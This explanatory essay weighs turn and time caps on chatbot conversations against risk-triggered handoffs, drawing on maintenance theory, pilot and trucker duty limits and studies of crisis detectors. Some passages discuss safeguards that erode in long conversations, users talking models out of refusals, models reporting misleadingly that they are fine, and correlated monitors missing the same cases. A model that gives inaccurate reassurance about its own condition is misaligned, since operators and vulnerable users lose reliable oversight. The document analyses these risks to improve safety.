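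If half of all handoffs fail in this way, then with the steadily rising hazard above, the best cap drops from 10 turns to about 6, and the average harm rises from 3.0 to about 4.5 failures per 1,000 turns. Unreliable handoffs need to happen more often because risk keeps building until one of them works.

However, the best cap is longer if part of the rise remains after a handoff. A fresh context does not make the user less tired or distressed. If half of the increase at each turn comes from the user and half from the text, b includes only the text's half, and the best cap goes from 10 turns to 14.

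Compaction probably falls between a full reset and no reset. Nakagawa also considers servicing that makes a machine somewhat younger, followed by replacement after a set number of services. An operator could similarly compact a conversation several times before starting again with a clean context.

Servicing can also make a machine worse. In 1943 two British squadrons of Liberator aircraft in Northern Ireland had about 40 planes, but only about 20 could fly at any given time. The biologist C. H. Waddington and his colleagues counted repairs by the hours a plane had flown since its last scheduled maintenance. *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) recounts that repairs rose just after maintenance, then settled at about six per ten flying hours and did not start rising again as the next service approached.

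Waddington concluded that the inspections were doing harm "by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". His group recommended longer intervals, better allocation of staff and clearer written instructions, and the effective size of the fleet grew by more than 60 per cent. Similarly, a chatbot could be most dangerous in its first turns after a handoff if the new session has lost a warning from the old one. Better handoff notes might then help more than changing the cap.

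A failure may also change the risk. Nakagawa concedes that a machine is often in worse condition after a quick repair than before the breakdown, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that one bad reply made later replies slightly worse. This is a reason to restart immediately after a detected failure instead of waiting for the cap. Nakagawa shows that when the owner replaces a machine at every failure, the best time for a scheduled replacement is the same as under the original policy or later. Good detection of bad replies would therefore weaken the case for a short cap.

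### When users leave or go elsewhere

The formula also assumes that users stay and accept the handoff. Suppose one in five users who reach the cap leaves for a less careful chatbot and spends 20 turns there, where the chance of a serious failure is 0.01 higher per turn. Each handoff then causes an average of 0.2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.04 extra serious failures, which raises K/L from 0.01 to 0.05. The best cap rises from 10 turns to about 22 with the steadily rising hazard, but if the hazard levels off, no cap is worth having any more.

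A handoff can do more harm than it prevents when a conversation is about to end. If a user needs 12 turns and the cap is 10, the restart lowers the hazard by 0.002 in each of the last two turns. That prevents 0.004 failures on average, while the handoff does as much harm as 0.01 failures. The handoff breaks even only if at least five turns follow it. Operators and users usually don't know how many turns remain, so a cap should be longer than the formula suggests if many conversations end shortly after reaching it.

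### Age or condition

The least realistic assumption is that all conversations are alike. Suppose the hazard rises by 0.002 per turn in one conversation out of ten and stays constant in the other nine. The average rise is still 0.0002 per turn, so the best single cap for all conversations is still 10 turns. Excluding the starting risk, the harm is 2.0 failures per 1,000 turns.

An operator who could recognise the risky conversations would restart them every three turns and never interrupt the others. The harm would fall to about 0.6 per 1,000 turns.

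In engineering terms, a fixed limit is time-based maintenance, which acts on a machine's age or use, and a risk trigger is condition-based maintenance, which acts on measured signs of wear. Age is a poor guide for many machine parts. The engineers Nowlan and Heap studied items from United Airlines' aircraft, and Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* reports that 89 per cent of these items did not wear out with age, so an age limit could not have made them more reliable. According to WBDG, a guide to building design and maintenance, Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate, whatever the limit.

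Conversations can also contain warning signs. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested nine models by asking them academic questions and then challenging their correct answers in up to eight follow-up messages. The study covered 36,951 turns and measured when a model first gave a wrong answer. An abrupt change of content from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard of a first wrong answer, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o.

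Li and colleagues then built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. They tested it on 140 other conversations, of which 88 ended in a wrong answer and 52 stayed correct. The monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76 per cent of the 88, with a median warning of two turns, and raised false alerts in 19 per cent of the 52. The failures came at turn 5.7 on average. A cap early enough to prevent most of them would have interrupted all 52 correct conversations, since each ran for the full eight turns.

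The monitor seems clearly better than a turn count for this task, but the researchers ran it on finished conversations, so they did not test whether acting on an alert would have prevented the error. A wrong answer on an academic quiz is also very different from harmful advice to a user in crisis.

### When the signal is too poor

Handing off conversations based on their condition can cause more harm than handing them off at a fixed age if the detector misses too many risky ones. In the example where one conversation in ten is risky, suppose that every conversation lasts 100 turns and that the detector raises no false alarms but misses half of the risky conversations. The hazard in the missed conversations keeps rising until they end, and the overall harm is about 5 failures per 1,000 turns, more than twice the harm under the common cap. False alarms would add unnecessary handoffs.

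In *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance*, de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga (2017) examine accuracy and four other factors: how the machine deteriorates, how severe its failures are, how long it takes to set up the maintenance, and how much variation there is in the level of wear at which it fails. Each has a counterpart in a conversation. A counsellor needs time to join, for example, and messages that precede a crisis for one user may be ordinary for another.

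de Jonge and Scarf, in *A review on maintenance optimization*, use the term delay time for the period between the first detectable defect and the failure. If a counsellor needs longer than this to arrive, even a perfectly accurate alert comes too late. An assistant that starts harming a user without any earlier sign has no delay time at all, so only a cap or a safer model could help.

Staffing also matters. *Use of survival analysis and simulation to improve maintenance planning* (2023) simulated two policies for replacing ageing transformers on the Dutch electricity grid. The existing policy used each transformer's real age, while the alternative used its "apparent age", which is higher than its real age if it has deteriorated unusually fast. The alternative was much better with enough staff, but not significantly different with too few. By analogy, a conversation with a user in a manic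 episode might have a high apparent age after three turns, but knowing this is little use to an operator with nobody available to take over.

### What a developer would have to measure

To choose a cap with this formula, a developer would need the failure rate at each turn after a fresh start, for each AI model and for different kinds of users. The rate should include repeated failures in one conversation, because the formula adds up all the harm, not just the first instance. Ordinary usage logs could give misleading rates, because chatbot users probably restart most often when a conversation is already going badly. Zhao cautions that an estimate of an agent's hazard can go wrong in a similar way if researchers rerun harder tasks more often.

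The developer would also need to know how far a handoff lowers the failure rate. It could take long test conversations, continue a random half of them and give the other half a fresh start, then compare the failures over the next 20 turns. The handoff itself can also cause harm by losing information and by leading users to give up or move to another service, which the developer may not be able to observe.

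Deciding how much worse a failure is than a handoff is partly a value judgement, and the answer will differ between a coding assistant and a companion chatbot. But when the hazard rises steadily, the best cap is proportional to the square root of K/L, so an estimate of K/L that is four times too high makes the cap only twice as long as it should be.

A risk trigger would require measuring how many dangerous conversations show a warning sign, how many harmless ones also show it, and how many turns pass between the sign and the failure.

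A developer could also test caps directly, without the formula, by randomly assigning users to a limit of 10, 20 or 40 turns or to no limit, while keeping crisis help available in every group. The average combined harm from failures and handoffs in each group would be the figure the model is meant to predict. If Microsoft had assigned Bing's different session caps at random and published the results, lawmakers would have some of these figures.

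## The case for combining both, as aviation does

Choosing the best single cap for an AI assistant would require measurements that no developer has published. Supporters of a combined rule think lawmakers can do without them by setting a generous outer limit and relying on judgement and data to handle problems that arise before that limit is reached.

A detector and a cap should each make up for some of the other's failures. Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 dangerous conversations in time, and the cap prevents harm in half of conversations, including those the detector misses. Ten would still end badly, compared with 20 with only the detector and 50 with only the cap. This assumes that the conversations the detector misses are as likely as the others to run long. If it mostly misses short ones, the cap will add little.

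Airline pilots already work under a rule of this kind.

### The American rule for passenger pilots

Congress ordered new fatigue rules after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. The rules, Part 117 of the US aviation regulations, took effect in January 2014.

The main limit applies to the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for a flight until the aircraft parks after the last flight of the duty. The limit depends on when the pilot starts and how many flights are scheduled. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117—Flight Duty Period* lists the limits for an ordinary two-pilot crew.

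| Start time | Two flights | Five flights | Seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 5:00 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 hours | 11.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 hours | 12.5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| 11:00 to 11:59 p.m. | 10 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |

The start time is a rough guide to the body clock, and extra flights mean extra take-offs and landings. Under the regulation published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024), an airline may not assign a scheduled duty longer than the limit, and a pilot may not accept one. The limit is half an hour shorter for pilots who have not adjusted to the local time zone.

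eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* also limits a pilot's total flying time to 100 hours in any 28 days and 1,000 hours in a year. Before each duty, the pilot must have at least ten hours off, including a chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep, and must have had 30 consecutive hours free within the past week.

The FAA's *Part 117—Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* also requires judgement, in its section on fitness for duty. Pilots must declare before each flight that they are fit to fly. If a pilot reports being too fatigued, the airline may not let that pilot continue, even if the pilot has duty hours left.

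Airlines collect data on fatigue through a fatigue risk management system. An airline that wants to exceed one of the limits can ask the FAA to approve such a system, but must show that the system protects against fatigue at least as well as the limit it replaces. The system must include training, a way for pilots to report fatigue, crew monitoring, incident reporting and an evaluation of the results. On a long overnight route, for example, an airline might have pilots keep sleep diaries and rate their sleepiness before landing, then move the departure time if too many were struggling with fatigue.

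### One pilot's roster

Suppose a pilot reports at 8 a.m. on Monday for two flights. Her duty limit is 14 hours, so she must finish by 10 p.m. Her airline has scheduled her to finish at 8 p.m., but thunderstorms delay the second flight and she now expects to park at 11 p.m.

Before take-off, the captain and the airline may extend the duty by up to two hours, because nobody could have foreseen the storms when planning the roster. This extension is one hour. Because it exceeds 30 minutes, the airline must report it to the FAA within ten days, and the pilot can't have another extension of more than 30 minutes until she has had 30 consecutive hours free. If the delay had arisen after take-off, the crew could have continued for as long as it took to land safely. If she had said at 9 p.m. that she was too tired to fly, the airline could not have let her fly, even though she still had an hour left.

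She parks at 11 p.m. and goes off duty. After ten hours' rest, she can next report at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the airline may schedule her for 12.5 hours if it gives her five flights. Or it could call her in at 2 a.m. on Wednesday for two flights. She would then have had 27 hours off, but her limit would be only nine hours, because she would be working through the low point of her body clock.

### The exemption for cargo

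FAA's *FAR Part 117* does not apply to cargo-only flights unless the airline chooses to follow it. If it doesn't, the older rules allow a two-pilot crew to be on duty for up to 16 hours in 24, whatever time they start.

The FAA excluded cargo because it estimated that the benefits would be much smaller than the cost to the airlines. A safety rule's benefits depend largely on how many deaths it prevents, and a cargo plane usually carries only a few people. Pilots' unions object that cargo crews do more of their flying at night, when fatigue is worst, and share runways and airspace with passenger planes. The UPS pilots' union sued, but a federal appeals court rejected its challenge in 2016.

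Both sides could cite the predawn crash of a UPS plane in Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013, which killed its two pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board listed fatigue among the contributing factors, which supports the unions' case that cargo pilots need protection too. But the board attributed the first officer's fatigue partly to how she had used her time off, which duty limits can't control.

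The FAA set different rules for cargo and passenger pilots based on who would be hurt, not on whether cargo pilots get less tired. Lawmakers do something similar when they cap children's use of companion chatbots but not adults' use of coding assistants.

### What Europe found inside its own limits

European flight-time rules have the same basic structure as Part 117, and the law requires the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to keep checking whether they work. EASA has commissioned two large studies, with results released in 2019 and 2025. In both, crew members rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 as the aircraft began its final descent, and the researchers counted 7 or more as high fatigue. A 7 means "sleepy, but no effort to keep awake". In a driving experiment, nearly half of the participants drove erratically or came close to an accident within minutes of giving that rating.

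Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, combined the results.

| Type of duty | Share with high fatigue | Duties measured |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 16% | Baseline |
| Late finish (after about 11 p.m.) | 31% | 156 |
| Night | 32% | 494 |
| Night, longer than 10 hours | 42% | 146 |
| Longer than 13 hours, started between 6 a.m. and 1:29 p.m. | 40% | 25 |

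The rules therefore leave many crew members sleepy just before one of the most demanding parts of the flight. After the first study, EASA concluded that fixed limits alone were not enough to prevent high fatigue at night. European rules already required extra fatigue management for night duties of more than ten hours, and regulators extended that requirement to all night duties and late arrivals.

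The evidence for a shorter limit is mixed. Longer duties were generally more tiring, but after statistical adjustment, night duties of more than ten hours were not significantly worse than shorter ones, and daytime duties of more than 13 hours were no worse than those of 11 to 13. Sleep in the previous 24 hours was a strong predictor of fatigue, and an airline can't tell from a roster how much someone has slept.

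In a companion report, also titled *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025) judged the basic design of the limits "sound", warned that tightening them further "could be ineffective", and recommended measures tailored to each operation instead. NLR, the Dutch research centre that led the second study, goes a little further in *Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members*, calling the limits "largely effective" and advising fatigue risk management for every duty of ten hours or more.

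"Largely effective" seems generous. Roelen and colleagues had said a limit might be inadequate if it allowed duties more tiring than daytime ones, and every type of duty they singled out was more tiring. The studies also compared different duties under the same rules, so they can show where fatigue is worst, but not how much worse it would be without the limits or whether fatigue risk management reduces it.

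Some of the tests were too small to settle much. European rules limit pilots called in from standby at home to 18 hours awake. The researchers examined only 16 such duties, and just one ended in high fatigue. Sleepiness on those duties was related to how much the crew had slept, but not clearly to how long they had been awake, so the limit may not protect a pilot who slept too little.

How tired crews felt also did not match how they performed. On short reaction-time tests, Sallinen and colleagues found no significant difference between tiring duties and ordinary ones. They concluded that these tests are not useful when crews take them unsupervised at work. This is plausible, since sleepy people can often rouse themselves for three minutes, but it means the case for extra measures rests mostly on crew members' own reports.

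### Too few accidents to tell

Airline accidents are too rare for accident records to show whether either part of the system works. Suppose fatigue caused one fatal accident every five years on average in some region, and a new rule halved the risk. The chance of a decade with no such accident would rise from about 14 to 37 per cent. So neither ten years without a fatal accident nor a single crash would be more than weak evidence about whether the rule worked.

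EASA (2026) published a broader assessment in June that also used surveys and reports of minor incidents. It found no systemic causal link between working conditions and poor safety outcomes, but fatigue was one of the two factors that came up most consistently, and there were important gaps in the data. Fatigue reports had increased in recent years. That could reflect badly on the system, if crews are more tired, or well on it, if they have become more willing to report fatigue.

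### Pilots who keep quiet

The flexible part of the system depends on pilots admitting they are tired. In *Watch for Fatigue*, an article for EASA, Franklin (2026) describes fatigue reports as essential safety information and says crews must be able to step down from a duty without fear of the consequences.

Many pilots do have that fear. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, received 7,198 responses to an online survey in August and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026). When fatigue made them unfit for duty, 37.2 per cent of respondents usually reported it, 16.8 per cent usually called in sick and 24.2 per cent usually flew and said nothing. Only 11.9 per cent trusted their airline's reporting system, compared with 12 per cent in the association's previous survey, according to ETSC's *Survey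 raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023).

Pilots chose whether to take part, and those with a grievance may have been keener to answer. The association also has an interest in the result. We can't tell from the survey what share of all European pilots fly unfit, but even a much smaller share would mean that airlines are managing fatigue with incomplete data. According to Garside (2025), a Ghent University study of 6,900 airline workers similarly found that crews felt increasing pressure to work long hours and hide signs of tiredness.

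The same pressure can affect decisions to extend a duty. In Europe, the captain can lengthen a duty when something unexpected happens, a power known as commander's discretion. In the 2026 survey, 38.3 per cent of respondents had used it in the previous four weeks, and 69.1 per cent were at least slightly worried about what would happen if they refused. Franklin argues that discretion should be exceptional and that airlines should never plan for it. If captains keep using it on the same route, the schedule is probably at fault.

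Commercial pressure can weaken fixed limits too. Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports that India deferred the second phase of stricter duty rules for pilots, due in November 2025, after the airline IndiGo's operations were badly disrupted. The regulator now says it will not relax the rules when they apply from March 2027. The deferral was at least public, whereas there is no record when a pilot doesn't report being tired.

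### Trucking and the electronic log

American truck drivers have a simpler limit of 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, whatever the time of day. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, federal law required most of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

The government expected mandatory electronic logs to prevent 1,844 truck crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Most large carriers had adopted electronic logs before the mandate, so the researchers could compare them with small carriers and independent drivers,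 for whom the logs were often new.

Drivers did obey the hour limits more closely. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 per cent soon after the mandate and by more than 50 per cent once inspectors enforced it strictly. But crashes did not fall, and they rose by 11.6 per cent among independent drivers and by 9 per cent among carriers with 2 to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Unsafe driving also increased, most at the smaller firms. Scott said in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that speeding tickets had gone up for small operators, probably because drivers were trying to work faster in the time they had.

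This makes sense if drivers are paid by the mile. A driver who used to cover the last 50 miles after the legal limit, and write down an earlier finishing time, now has to fit those miles into the 11 hours or lose the pay. Trucking law also forbids driving while too tired to be safe, but the new device recorded only the hours.

The study is better evidence of this change in behaviour than of a lasting effect on crashes. The Truckers Report gives weekly averages from an early version, with 1,717 crashes before the mandate, 1,912 in the first months of light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. The light period fell in winter, when roads are more dangerous, so the rise in the raw figures may have little to do with the logs. A benefit of 1,844 fewer crashes a year is also only about 35 a week, or 2 per cent of the total, which would be hard to detect in a few months of data. The increases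 among small firms are more troubling, because the comparison with large carriers should remove the effect of the season.

Enforcing a time limit more strictly can therefore fail to make people safer if they respond by taking other risks. A child with ten minutes left under Adam's Law might rush into a difficult subject or move to another company's chatbot. A regulator who measured only session length would count either response as full compliance.

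### The same structure for an AI assistant

An AI assistant could have a version of each part of the aviation system.

| Part | Airline pilots | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outer limit | 9 to 14 hours on duty | A maximum number of turns in one context and, for some users, a maximum time per day |
| Limits by type of use | Vary with start time and number of flights | Vary with the product, the user's age and the hour |
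| Self-report | The pilot declares that they are unfit | The model or the user signals that something is wrong |
| Outside monitoring | Fatigue data, audits and regulators' studies | A separate detector, repeated safety tests and independent audits |
| Logged exceptions | Up to two extra hours, with a report to the FAA | A few extra turns for a recorded reason |

The outer limit needs two numbers, one in turns to protect the quality of the replies and one in time to protect the user.

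Chatbot laws have copied Part 117's limits by type of use less than any other part of it. Adam's Law sets the same default one-hour limit for a child at 4 p.m. and at 1 a.m. A limit modeled on the pilots' table would be shorter at night, when the user is probably tired. A programmer's assistant could have a much higher turn limit than a companion chatbot, but only if tests showed that its safeguards kept working in longer conversations.

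AI developers can do a kind of outside monitoring that airlines can't, because they can test a copy of a conversation. An operator can copy a conversation at turn 100, send the copy a set of test messages and see whether its safeguards still work, without disturbing the user's own conversation. Users should know that their messages may be used in these tests. Testing every conversation would be expensive, but a random sample would show how the failure rate changes with conversation length. Regulators could then use the results to revise the limits, as EASA's studies were meant to help it revise its own.

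Logged exceptions would make the outer limit less disruptive. If a programmer reached the turn limit halfway through moving a database, the application could allow 20 more turns, once, and record why. A developer whose product regularly needs extensions should conclude that the limit is too low or that the summaries it passes to fresh contexts are too poor, much as an airline should review a route where captains keep extending their duty.

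A conversation about suicide needs a rule closer to the one for delays after take-off. The conversation could continue past the limit until a counsellor takes over, and the operator would then log the overrun.

### A model is a poor judge of itself

The comparison between pilots and models is weakest for self-reports. A pilot who gives a sleepiness rating of 8 is describing a bodily state, and Sallinen and colleagues found that such ratings rise with shorter sleep and longer duties. When a model reports that it is working normally, it generates that report from the same context that may have weakened its safeguards. The report may also imitate what people say, as some models' explanations apparently did in the marshmallow test when they cited tiredness as the reason for giving in.

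Pilots hide fatigue because they fear for their jobs. A model has no job to lose, but its training may have made reassuring answers more likely, and a user who can talk it out of a refusal can probably talk it into reporting that it is working well. Before relying on a model's reports about its own condition, a developer would have to collect them at random points in many conversations and check whether they predicted later failures.

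Under Part 117, a pilot who feels unfit can stop early, but one who feels wide awake at hour 14 can't carry on for that reason alone. An operator could sensibly take the same precaution with a model, letting its report of trouble end a conversation or call for help but never letting a favourable report extend one.

### Many copies, one fault

Pilots also get tired independently of one another, and a tired captain usually has a second pilot in the next seat. But millions of people may be talking to copies of one model, all with the same weaknesses.

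A service with a million conversations a day and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure in each would average 1,000 failures a day. If the failures are independent, there will be about that many every day. If they all come from one shared fault, the service could run for nearly three years without a failure and then fail in all million conversations on a single day. Real services fall somewhere in between. For instance, an update that makes a model more inclined to agree with its users would affect everyone at once but harm only some of them.

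A duty limit for each conversation does little about a fault that every copy of a model shares. A fresh context removes the old text, but the new copy has the same training as the one it replaces, so it has the same fault. Monitoring can have the same weakness. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous conversations and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. But if both come from the same model and miss the same cases, together they still miss 10 per cent.

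Aviation deals with shared faults through rules for aircraft rather than crews. In 2019, after two crashes, regulators around the world grounded every Boeing 737 MAX, including those that had flown without trouble. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be a limit on the whole model: the operator would count alarms across all conversations and return to an earlier version if the rate jumped. An operator with a million conversations a day might see the jump within hours, while an aviation regulator can wait years for enough accidents to reveal a pattern. The operator would still need a detector built differently enough from the model to catch the model's errors.

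## Whether risk triggers work in time and whether anyone is there to answer

Under a combined rule, risk triggers must catch any problem that arises before the outer limit. If the limit is an hour and a user hints at suicide in the tenth minute, protection over the next fifty minutes depends on whether the system detects the hint and, in serious cases, whether a person is free to respond.

OpenAI's announcements of its alerts to parents and trusted contacts don't give the sensitivity or specificity of the detector the alerts rely on. Outside researchers have tested how well chatbots and detectors recognise a crisis, mostly with simulated users. The results depend heavily on how plainly the user speaks.

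### Hints over several turns

Many safety tests send a chatbot one explicit message about suicide and check whether it offers help. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) gave three open-source mental health chatbots 50 such messages. The chatbots offered appropriate crisis resources in 92, 88 and 85 per cent of cases.

The researchers then had another language model simulate patients reacting to the chatbot's replies. A dismissive reply raised a patient's distress and lowered their trust, and a sympathetic one did the opposite. At each turn the patient could, for example, express more distress, ask for validation or reveal something serious. A search algorithm explored many possible conversations and focused on those that seemed to be going badly.

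It found 67 ways for a conversation to fail. In 15 of them the chatbot did not recognise a growing crisis, and each of the three chatbots had at least four such failures. These failures occurred when the patient disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns, for instance by wondering whether anyone would notice if they were gone.

In one example, the user says at turn 1 that nothing seems to matter. At turn 5 the user says everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot replies that feeling like a burden is painful and understandable. By turn 12 the user sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot calls their exhaustion valid. Each reply sounds kind, so a detector that scored them one at a time might pass them all. A trigger that recognised the remark at turn 5 would have left seven turns to act, but one that required the word "suicide" would not have fired by turn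 12.

The algorithm was designed to search for failures, so the 67 it found can't be read as a failure rate. A random search with the same computing power found only 29. The chatbots were small and specialised, but Mock and colleagues found that much newer chatbots also responded poorly to indirect signs of suicide risk.

Chandra and colleagues recommend adding up warning signs across turns and sessions, and acting on weaker evidence when a user's history suggests danger. This would probably catch more people who only hint that they are at risk, but it would also flag more people who are just tired or quoting a song.

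A detector can also catch more cases if it waits for the user to say more, though some users will leave first. In Mock and colleagues' study, chatbots recognised a warning sign more often once the teenager had explained the situation.

### Why a good test score may not last

*TherapyProbe* also compares its detector's judgements with human labels on 150 conversation segments. The detector looked for failures by the chatbot rather than danger in the user, but both kinds of detector can miss cases and raise false alarms. For missed crises, this detector's recall (sensitivity) was 74 per cent, and its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 82 per cent.

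Precision depends on how common the problem is. The researchers chose the 150 segments to include every kind of failure, so missed crises were far more frequent than in everyday use. If 25 of the 150 segments contained missed crises, the detector would have caught 18 or 19 of them and wrongly flagged about 4 of the other 125, for a specificity of about 97 per cent.

If the same detector monitored ordinary conversations, and missed crises occurred in 0.15 per cent of them, only about 3 per cent of its alerts would be correct. The public can therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that a detector is "82 per cent accurate" unless the developer also says what share of the test cases contained missed crises.

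### Advice that comes too early

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond badly to the user in the following weeks. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an assistant with memory adjusted its advice as a user recovered.

The researchers started with chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months. They used a language model to turn the histories into simulated users, then varied the users' tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 versions. They ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. Halfway through most simulations, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Some users never mentioned it again, while others came back to it and showed signs of recovery, stalled progress or a mixture of progress and hopelessness. The control simulations had no crisis.

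The researchers worked with mental health professionals to define two kinds of bad timing. Advice is premature when it requires more than the user is ready to do, and lagging when it falls behind what the user has already shown they can do. For example, a plan to find a therapist, tell an employer and take up running may be premature for someone who has barely slept since the crisis. If someone has already asked for a therapist's number, suggesting another breathing exercise is lagging advice.

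The assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well after a crisis than at the same point in a control conversation. The difference came largely from premature advice, which was most common when recovery had stalled. When users brought the crisis up again, premature advice became less frequent, but lagging advice did not. The way users spoke also affected when and how often the assistant gave advice.

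The assistant rarely gave plainly unproductive advice. More often it left out steps that clinicians expected, such as following up and planning what to do next. An audit limited to whether the assistant recognised the crisis and offered a phone number would miss these omissions. The results also suggest that a trigger should lead to more than one response. For example, if a user reveals suicidal thoughts, someone or something should check on them the next day.

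This study is a simulation, though a more realistic one than most. Human reviewers judged 88 per cent of the simulated messages to be in character, the same share as for real messages. That suggests the wording was realistic, but not that real people would recover in the same way. The researchers also tested only one assistant, built on a Gemma 4 model, and another might be more patient or more forgetful.

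### 13.6 million alerts a week

Very large services need extremely accurate detectors, because even a small error rate affects millions of users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. In September 2026, it reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, 1.8 million people now show such signs each week.

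Suppose a detector assesses each user once a week with 90 per cent sensitivity. Suppose also that a person spends 20 minutes on each alert and that a full-time worker spends all 40 hours of the week on alerts. The table shows the results for two levels of specificity.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning, flagged | 1.62 million | 1.62 million |
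| Users with signs of suicidal planning, missed | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Other users flagged | 12.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Total alerts | 13.6 million | 2.8 million |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 57% |
| Hours of work | 4.5 million | 940,000 |
| Full-time staff | 113,000 | 23,500 |

In this illustrative calculation, raising specificity by less than one percentage point removes nearly four-fifths of the work. Even with no false alarms, responding to the 1.62 million correctly flagged users would take 13,500 people, so better software alone can't make the job small.

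The number of staff needed also depends on the assumed 20 minutes. A reviewer who only reads a flagged passage might finish in five, which would cut the staff to about 28,000 or 5,900. A counsellor who talks to someone in danger may need an hour.

The specificity in the table also applies to a whole week of use, and a detector that scores every message has many chances to raise a false alarm in that time. If a user sends 100 harmless messages in a week and the detector has 99.9 per cent specificity on each, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9.5 per cent. At that rate, the service would wrongly flag more than 100 million people a week. To wrongly flag only one user in 1,000, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.999 per cent per message.

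Developers can reduce the number of alerts by passing those from a quick classifier to a slower model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose the second model dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms from the 99 per cent detector but also 10 per cent of the real cases. Alerts would fall from 13.6 million to about 2.1 million, of which 71 per cent would be correct, but the number of people missed would rise from 180,000 to 342,000.

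Operators can also reserve people for the most serious cases and let the software handle the rest, as OpenAI does with its small team of reviewers. At 20 minutes a case, 100 full-time reviewers could review 12,000 cases a week, less than 1% of the correct alerts in the table.

### Waiting for a person

An operator with enough staff for an average week may still have too few at midnight. Suppose ten counsellors spend an average of 20 minutes with each user, so they can help 30 people an hour. If 24 users an hour arrive at random and some conversations take much longer than others, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 4 minutes. If demand rises by a sixth, to 28 users an hour, the average wait rises to about 23 minutes. Above 30 an hour, the queue keeps growing until people give up.

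False alarms lengthen the wait for people who are really in danger. With the less specific detector, 88 per cent of the people in the queue would have shown no signs of suicidal planning. An operator can put the most urgent cases first, but only if the detector ranks them correctly, and indirect disclosures are the ones it is most likely to rank too low.

Even a prompt review may be too slow for a short conversation. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour, which is a demanding target, but a user who writes about suicide for ten minutes will often have left before the reviewer finishes. California lawmakers considered a much slower standard in SB 1119, which as of July 2026 gave operators up to 12 hours to notify a linked parent of a substantial risk to a child, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

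Many state laws rely on crisis lines instead of the operator's own staff. If one in ten of the 1.62 million correctly flagged users followed a link to a crisis line, crisis lines around the world would receive 162,000 extra contacts a week. Handling them at 20 minutes each would take 1,350 more full-time counsellors. A chatbot company can double its referrals overnight by changing a threshold, much faster than crisis lines can hire enough counsellors to respond. Users who get no answer may be less willing to try again.

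The reviewers and counsellors get tired too. In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each alert handles 24. If 12 per cent are correct, only about three involve someone with signs of suicidal planning, and the reviewer must spot them among 21 false alarms. This resembles the radar operator's task, in which people begin to miss rare signals. If a more specific detector raises the share of correct alerts to 57 per cent, the reviewer reads about 14 such conversations a day, which is less monotonous but probably much more upsetting.

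These workers need duty limits for the same reasons that doctors do. They also need handoffs at the end of a shift, since a user may still be in danger when the reviewer goes home. Shortening their shifts without hiring more people could lead to more mistakes. In the ROSTERS trial, residents on shorter shifts had more patients each and made more errors.

### The human takeover that China dropped

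China came close to requiring a live human response. On 27 December 2025 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Article 11 set out several levels of response:

- An operator had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if it found extreme emotions or addiction.
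- If it found a serious risk to life, health or property, the chatbot had to give prepared replies that comforted the user, encouraged them to seek help and told them how to reach professionals.
- If a user explicitly raised carrying out suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the operator had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly.

The regulator and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. They came into force on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

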